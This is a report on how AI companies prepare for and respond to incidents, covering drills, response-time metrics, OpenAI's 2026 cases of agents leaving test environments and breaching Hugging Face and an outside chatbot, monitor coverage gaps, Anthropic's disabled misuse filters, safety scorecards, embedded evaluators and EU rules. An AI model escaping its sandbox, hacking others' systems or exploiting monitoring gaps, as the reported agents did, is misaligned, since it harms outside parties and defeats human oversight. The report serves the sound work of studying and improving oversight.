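The 63 hours run from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. Losing the stop control delays the response by two hours, which the company can tolerate. If it also loses weekend paging, the response takes more than twice as long as the agent needs. The company has found a cliff edge, which a second person on call would remove.

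### How to run an exercise

The nuclear tests relied mainly on calculations and documents. An engineer can calculate that a battery lasts eight hours, but only a drill shows whether the night shift can find and connect the spare generator in that time. An exercise for an AI company might run as follows.

1. **Scenario.** The assessor starts from a failure the company could not accept and works back to a plausible first sign, such as a phone call from a stranger whose servers one of the company's agents has entered. The people under test should not write the scenario or know when it will start.
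2. **Surprise events.** Facilitators add complications at set times. The engineer on call doesn't answer, the stop command has no effect, or a second agent starts behaving in the same way. They keep adding them until the response breaks down, since an exercise that everyone passes does not reveal the margin.
3. **Clocks.** An observer writes down when the activity began, when an alert went out, when a person read it, when someone decided to act and when the activity ended.
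4. **Decision rights.** The company states beforehand who may stop a training run without asking anyone, who takes over if that person is away, and what happens if nobody decides by the deadline.
5. **Review.** Staff compare the observer's times with the system's records, then give each fix an owner and a date. They repeat the exercise once they have made the fixes.

The review needs records that neither staff nor agents can alter. OpenAI recommended write-once storage for this purpose in guidelines for training frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

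A tabletop exercise costs little and quickly shows who believes they have the authority to act. It can't show whether the stop command works, so a company also needs to stop a real, harmless run periodically. The assessor should finish with five numbers.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the activity until someone able to respond receives an alert |
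| Time to decide | From the alert until an authorised person, or an automatic rule, orders a stop |
| Time to stop | From the order until the activity has ended |
| Time to restore | From the stop until normal work safely resumes |
| Share monitored | Activity that the monitors cover, divided by all activity of that kind |

The time taken to restore a service matters most to the people who depend on it, and financial supervisors ask firms to set a limit on that time, called an impact tolerance. For the other measures, such as response time, the slowest result matters as much as the average. A team that usually responds in ten minutes but takes two days over a holiday is unprepared for an incident during the holiday.

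### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after leaving the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitors for misbehaviour were not active during these tests. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models that its own staff used, because it considered these the riskiest.

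Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May an internal OpenAI team had noticed that models under test had reached the internet. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face 55 days later, on 20 July, and moved to shut it down. The company conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI could treat these 55 days as slow detection and buy more monitoring, or as a slow decision and make sure that a team that sees something alarming knows whom to tell, and that this person can halt the work. The May activity was an early sign rather than the breach itself, so a prompt response would have had to rely on incomplete evidence. Organisations can rehearse acting on such evidence with exercises that start with an ambiguous message to a junior employee.

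OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a large margin, but it depends on how fast the agents work. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. If agents like those in July sped up by the same factor, the 30 hours would shrink to about 11.

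### What a replay can show

The replay is good evidence that the new monitoring covers the gap OpenAI knew about, but much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI ran the test itself, after it had studied the incident and while it was improving the monitors. Live agents might also change course in response to a defence, which recorded agents cannot do. OpenAI said its responders would have had time to interrupt the activity, but the replay timed only the alert and did not require anyone to decide what to do or stop the agents.

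One success is also weak evidence of how often the monitors work. Monitors that caught only 5% of incidents would pass a single random test one time in twenty. Twenty successes out of twenty would rule out any detection rate below about 86% at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI may have enough material for such a test. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions online. Its engineers could tune the monitors on half of these and let an outside group test them on the other half.

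OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming (attempts by friendly testers to defeat the safeguards) alongside recorded incidents. These methods cover more than the incidents already known. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many simulated attacks went undetected.

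### The September event

OpenAI faced an unplanned test on Sunday 20 September, about a month after it announced its new safeguards. During a training run, a model that was not permitted to access the internet reached an outside chatbot. Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The model receives its first answer from outside | 0 |
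| 10:02 | Highest-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person confirms that they are reviewing the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

The monitors met OpenAI's targets. They flagged the event within 15 minutes, and a human began reviewing it three minutes after the alert. Unlike the July replay, this was a new event, so it is better evidence that the monitoring works in general. However, a separate detector that could have caught the traffic did not cover that environment.

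The response then stalled for almost two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether staff should have stopped it. OpenAI had published a rule in August that gives the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. By that rule the run should have ended by 10:32, two hours before it did.

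The rule was sensible, but it didn't make clear enough that people had to act if the automatic stop failed. An exercise in which the stop unexpectedly failed would probably have revealed this in an afternoon. As of late October, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would automatically pause a run if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The incident did little apparent harm. The model was trying to identify the writer of a blog post, and it gave up without an answer. A model with a more harmful aim would have had 164 minutes to pursue it. There may also have been another lapse that weekend. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn's article appeared.

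OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It had said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further red-teaming. Stating these conditions in advance is good practice, because managers under pressure to resume can't easily change them. An 11-day halt every month would take up more than a third of the company's training time, which gives it a strong reason to prevent such incidents but also a reason to call the next one minor.

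### A 35-second stop control

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the model can produce no more output for that job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system refuses every request if Control Room breaks down. This is the safer way to fail, but an outage would halt all the research that depends on Control Room and tempt staff to create exceptions, so an assessor should ask how many exist.

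Control Room shortens only the last step of a response. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin when the instruction arrives. Control Room would have saved more than two hours in September if staff had spent the delay looking for a way to shut the run down, but almost nothing if they had spent it deciding whether to. OpenAI has not published how the time was divided, so an exercise should time the decision and the stop separately. Control Room also cannot undo what an agent has already done on someone else's computers.

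CIOL adds that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many stops followed false alarms. A control that staff use every week is more trustworthy than one they have never tried, because frequent use shows that it works and that people are willing to use it.

### How much activity the monitors cover

Fast responses help little if the monitors miss much of the activity. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the monitoring that OpenAI had in place up to 21 July. They estimated that it was set up to check only 75% to 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If incidents were equally likely anywhere in that traffic, 6% to 25% of them would go unchecked. After three incidents, the chance that at least one had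 gone unchecked would be 17% to 58%.

Incidents are more likely in some work than in other work, so coverage figures should be broken down by type of work. The July agents, for example, were working with their usual restrictions removed, and misbehaviour is more likely in that setting than in routine coding. OpenAI has since widened its coverage to all internal deployments that use tools and to every training run and evaluation involving its most capable models.

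Monitoring an activity also does not guarantee that a person will hear about a problem in time. Diario TI reports that alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour, but that alerts from other work reach people only during working hours, if at all, because there are too many false alarms. If a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in a thousand, staff receive 100 false alarms a day, which take 25 hours to check at 15 minutes each. But at the invented company with no weekend paging, an alert raised on Friday evening would wait until Monday morning, twice as long as July's agents needed.

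OpenAI also checks for problems that its monitors miss. Lightweight detectors screen all the monitored activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough reviewers. The company also sends those reviewers a random 5% of the cases the detectors did not flag. If the reviewers found two real problems in that sample, there would probably be about 40 among all the unflagged cases. The estimate depends on the reviewers, which are AI models and might overlook the same things as the detectors. Any organisation can copy the method, and an assessor can ask for the result.

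### Anthropic's missing filters

Measuring response times does not show whether a safeguard is switched on. Anthropic's misuse filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges in that period.

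A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so anyone reading the records would have seen no dangerous requests, even if people had made them. Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, so the company had no particular reason to check them.

Two routine checks would have exposed the gap.

- **A planted request.** Staff regularly send a harmless test message that the filter should always block, through every route by which people can reach a model. They check that the filter blocks it and that the log records it.
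- **A count.** Staff compare the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the filters examined, and account for any difference.

A weekly planted request would have found the problem after about 3 million exchanges instead of 133 million, but only if someone had remembered to test the contractor platforms, which Anthropic had overlooked. Comparing the models' total output with the number of exchanges the filters examined is more reliable here because it includes routes nobody remembered to test. The contractor platforms produced roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and the filters examined none of them. Some differences between the two counts will be legitimate because companies exempt certain internal research, so each exemption needs an owner and an expiry date.

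Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message people had sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

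The weak point is that staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding no genuine cases in those 30 is consistent with as many as 34 among the 378. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a would-be attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors, and such a person's requests would look most ordinary in these transcripts. Reading the remaining transcripts would have taken a few people a few days.

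A separate incident on the same platforms shows why an assessor should not rely on a single time measurement. A few contractors had used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the flaw had been open to use for several weeks.

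## Scoring an organisation from outside

Planted requests and surprise exercises require access to an organisation's systems, which few outsiders have. So most outsiders judge AI developers by what the developers publish, and two organisations produce scorecards on this basis. SaferAI, which helped develop the attack-chain models described earlier, scores developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades a wider range of conduct. A few evaluators have also begun to work inside the developers, on terms that the developers largely set.

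### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Some figures differ between versions of their paper, and this report uses the latest, dated March 2026. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). They weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally towards the total.

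| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 51% |

The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. The last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A typical company could raise its score from 18% to 51% by copying the best company on each criterion, and it could hardly call a commitment impractical if a rival has already made it. In risk analysis, copying would do little for OpenAI, because the combined best score is only slightly above its 28%.

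All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to find kinds of danger they had not already listed. Three mentioned that testing might reveal new risks, but none described a deliberate search. This supports Collman and colleagues' complaint that companies guard only against dangers they can foresee.

Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can challenge them. Small differences between companies' totals mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). The paper discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

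The scores measure whether a commitment exists, so a company can earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything, or for a promise it later breaks. xAI had committed to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's cyber test results exceeded them. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4, dropped the thresholds.

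Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". This rewards commitments that outsiders can check, but a company that breaks a firm promise can outscore a company that keeps a vague one. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% applies to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with a policy that no longer promises to pause.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

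The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Summer edition, published in July, appears to be the latest as of early December. FLI gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

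| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0, F = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

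The index covers matters that SaferAI leaves out, including military contracts, whistleblower protection and how companies responded to past incidents. Some indicators have little to do with preparedness. One records whether a company answered FLI's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which FLI organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both reflect a company's openness and attitudes more than its ability to stop a misbehaving agent.

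The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, but every domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade. If an expert weighted the indicators equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would count for about 4.2% of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7%. Two Cs produce the same average as an A and an F, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

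FLI acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess some essential practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

### What an average hides

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If one firm scores 90 for governance and 10 for incident response, and another scores 50 for both, they both average 50. The first has excellent policies and an attentive board but could not contain an incident. Using each firm's lowest score instead gives the first firm 10 and the second 50.

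The minimum is the better measure when every part has to work. For example, a company has to detect an incident, decide to act and stop the activity, and excellent detection is of little use if the company cannot stop a model. An average makes more sense when one safeguard can replace another, as when two filters screen the same requests. The geometric mean of two scores, which is the square root of their product, is a compromise that gives 30 for the first firm and 50 for the second.

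The choice affects the published rankings of the five companies that appear on both scorecards.

| Company | SaferAI overall | SaferAI lowest dimension | FLI overall | FLI lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | C | D |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | F | F |

If SaferAI ranked companies by their lowest score on any dimension, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic on its scorecard. If FLI graded companies the same way, six of the nine would fail instead of three, because six received an F for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.

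Using a firm's lowest area score as its overall rating makes the rating depend entirely on one score, which may be the least accurate. If a firm deserved 50 in each of four areas and each measurement had a typical error of 10 points, its lowest score would be about 40 on average. Adding more areas would lower it further. An assessor can avoid both problems by publishing the score for each area and setting a minimum for the essential ones, so that a firm scoring below 30 on incident response, for example, cannot receive a good overall rating.

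The two scorecards also rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. FLI, which also considers research and conduct, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anyone using a score should therefore check whether it rates a company's written policy or its wider behaviour.

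### Whether preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

A score is more useful if it predicts how well an organisation will cope. Nobody can test this properly for AI yet, but COVID-19 tested similar scores in public health. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. The pandemic began within months, and both countries went on to report some of the highest death rates among rich nations.

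Three studies in 2020 found that the index did not predict how well countries handled the disease. Haider and colleagues found no correlation between countries' scores and either how quickly they detected the disease or their death rates. Abbey and colleagues found that the scores did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded. Aitken and colleagues found that higher-scoring countries reported more cases and deaths.

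These studies relied on reported figures from early in the pandemic. A country with good laboratories and records counts a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and older people are much more likely to die of the disease. An invented example shows how far these two factors can distort a comparison.

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
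|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million | 900 | 450 |
| Share of deaths that the country counts | 90% | 30% |
| Actual deaths per million | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Deaths expected from the population's age | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The well-prepared country reports twice as many deaths, but its actual death rate is a third lower. Allowing for its older population, it has done three times as well.

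In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published an analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. They estimated infections instead of relying on reported cases, and allowed for differences such as age. They still found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates tended to be lower in countries with less corruption and more trust in the government and other people.

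Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, found instead that countries with higher scores had lower death rates after two adjustments. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), which include those that countries failed to attribute to the disease, and they compared each country's figure with what its age structure would predict.

Ledesma and colleagues used a better measure of deaths than the 2020 studies, so the early verdict that the index was useless or worse was premature. But several of them had helped produce the index. Countries that score well also tend to be richer, so the association between scores and deaths cannot show that their preparations saved lives. The *Lancet* analysis looked at infections and fatality rates separately, which may explain part of the difference in results. The evidence suggests that preparedness scores are somewhat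 informative, but not enough to rely on a country's rank.

Counting incidents at AI companies would create the same problem as counting deaths. A company that detects 90% of its 50 incidents reports 45, while one that detects 20% of its 150 reports 30 and looks safer. A fair comparison would require estimating what each company misses, for example from the share of simulated attacks that its monitors detect. There are also so few companies that it would be hard to show that scores predict outcomes. With nine, the correlation between them would need to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

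Events since the scorecards appeared are only anecdotal evidence, but they are not encouraging. FLI's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment on evidence up to 3 June. By then an OpenAI team had seen the first signs of the trouble that led to July's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic scored highest for risk treatment on SaferAI's scorecard, for a policy dated May 2025, the same month its biological misuse filters stopped running on contractor platforms. Both scorecards rated what companies had published, so neither could have detected these failures.

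### Internal audit and outside reviews

Internal auditors check whether their organisation follows its own rules. In banks and other regulated industries they normally report to the board, so that the managers they examine can't easily suppress their findings. But seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on involving internal audit, and only Anthropic's described anything like an executive risk officer.

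Internal auditors can see almost everything, but the company can edit or delay their reports, or keep them from the public. On 29 September 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord with the White House that should make it harder to hide reports within the company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should have an internal team to oversee its safety controls and an outside party to assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from both.

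An outside reviewer of a risk report typically checks the company's argument and some of the private evidence behind it. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, and assessed how much the company had redacted and its reasons for doing so. Seeing the redacted passages lets a reviewer tell the public whether any of them would change its conclusion. For its later review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR also saw answers to more than two dozen questions.

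A company may want to withhold more as a reviewer learns more about it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's progress drew on internal data and staff interviews, and that the company's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

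Embedded evaluators work in a company's offices and on its systems for months, which lets them look for problems that the company did not choose to show them. Six METR employees have had this kind of access at Anthropic since October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says they have company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

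Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms were an improvement.

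Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Because SecureBio is in the first tier, Anthropic can veto publication of its review, which covers one of Anthropic's most serious hazards. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

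### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Two months later the company announced its first four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will check whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

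The projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and approves which Transluce staff take part.

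OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In August, OpenAI was using Astra only internally when it said that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under such terms, an assessor who had found a dangerous fault in Astra could not have published it before the model's release.

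The rule therefore keeps the public from learning about models while only the company can act on the risk. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee can act on a warning that the public never sees, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did.

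OpenAI also limits what assessors can publish from conversations with its staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also means Apollo could not publish an employee's account of an ignored warning if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo found no other evidence.

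Access to employees is also narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees not on a pre-approved list contact the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

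Von Arx's criticism is well founded. The most important evidence in July was that a team had seen a warning eight weeks earlier, and an assessor is more likely to find evidence like that in messages or conversations than in test results. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks all four assessors are credible, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

The arrangements differ mainly in who has the final word on publication.

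| Arrangement | Who can redact | Who can delay | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The company | The company |
| METR's review of Anthropic's automated research case | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow limits | Anthropic in effect, if it is slow to settle redactions | Nobody, for findings on risks, incidents and practices |
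| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, by request | OpenAI in part, through limits on internal models (Transluce) and staff remarks (Apollo) |

An outside assessor's right to explain what is missing from its report is almost as useful as a right to publish everything. Apollo says that OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then give less weight to a favourable report if OpenAI refused the most important requests.

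### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The companies choose their own evaluators, which gives those evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them, and money can add to the pressure. In September Anthropic appointed the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better.

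The non-profits METR and Transluce are less exposed to commercial pressure because they take no payment for their assessments, though both use computing power that the companies provide. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Commercial ties can also take other forms. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.

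Scorecards could help here because, unlike an embedded evaluator, they can compare companies. FLI already asks companies about their evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties. It could also grade the terms of access, including whether the evaluator can publish without approval, speak to any employee and report on unreleased models. A company would then lose marks for a restrictive contract even if the resulting review was favourable.

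## What regulators require of AI developers

Scorecards and embedded evaluators rely on what a developer agrees to disclose, whereas a regulator can demand information and fine a company that withholds it. By early December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force on severe risks from frontier AI, and New York's law was weeks from taking effect. The US federal government was reviewing some models before release under rules it had not published.

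Lawmakers cannot write the size of an unknown risk into a statute, but they can set thresholds for something measurable, such as computing power or the number of deaths. They can also let developers choose their own limits and penalise breaches, or have officials test models before release. The EU and the two states combine fixed thresholds with self-set limits, while the federal government relies on testing.

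| Regime | Models or companies covered | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | A risk framework, and a report on each model before release | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | A published framework, a report on each new model and summaries of risks from internal use | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
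| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US federal framework | Models that pass unpublished criteria | Access for up to 30 days before release | A group led by the National Security Agency | None, because the framework is formally voluntary |

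### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models. A developer can meet them by signing the Code of Practice and following its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For each model, a signatory works through four steps.

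1. **Identify.** The developer lists the risks the model might pose, using evidence that includes past incidents and near misses. It must always include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then writes scenarios for each risk.
2. **Analyse.** It tests the model, partly with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
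3. **Decide.** It compares the results with limits it has already set, allowing a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and start again, and withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary.
4. **Report.** Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that argument stop holding.

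The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A developer has two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. Its limits must be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company therefore cannot loosen its tolerance just before a release. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Few other rules push companies to compare the pace of progress with the time they need to build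 safeguards.

The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so the approach fails if a developer sets its limits too high. A developer may also express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which, like Anthropic's "low", does not show the guesses behind it. The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of its completion, but the public sees only a summary, so outsiders cannot easily challenge either choice.

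The Code exempts developers from its security rules for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, and it is reasonable for theft because a thief could download the better model instead. But a model can be weaker overall and still stronger at one dangerous task, so an assessor should check which capabilities the developer compared.

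The Code gives outside evaluators firmer rights than some companies do. Developers must normally give enough evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. These rights cover models on the market, so they would not help someone who found a fault in a model the company uses only internally.

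The computing threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. In 2025 they asked the Commission to update the threshold and expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. If the workload grows without more staff, officials will have less time to question each developer's reasoning.

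### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers for help but could not compel them. In the spring, the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began.

The Office can now demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

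The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal enforcement powers available if they are not enough. Discussion suits a field in which neither regulators nor developers know the right answer, and companies may be franker when they do not expect a fine. But it leaves little public evidence of whether a developer changed anything.

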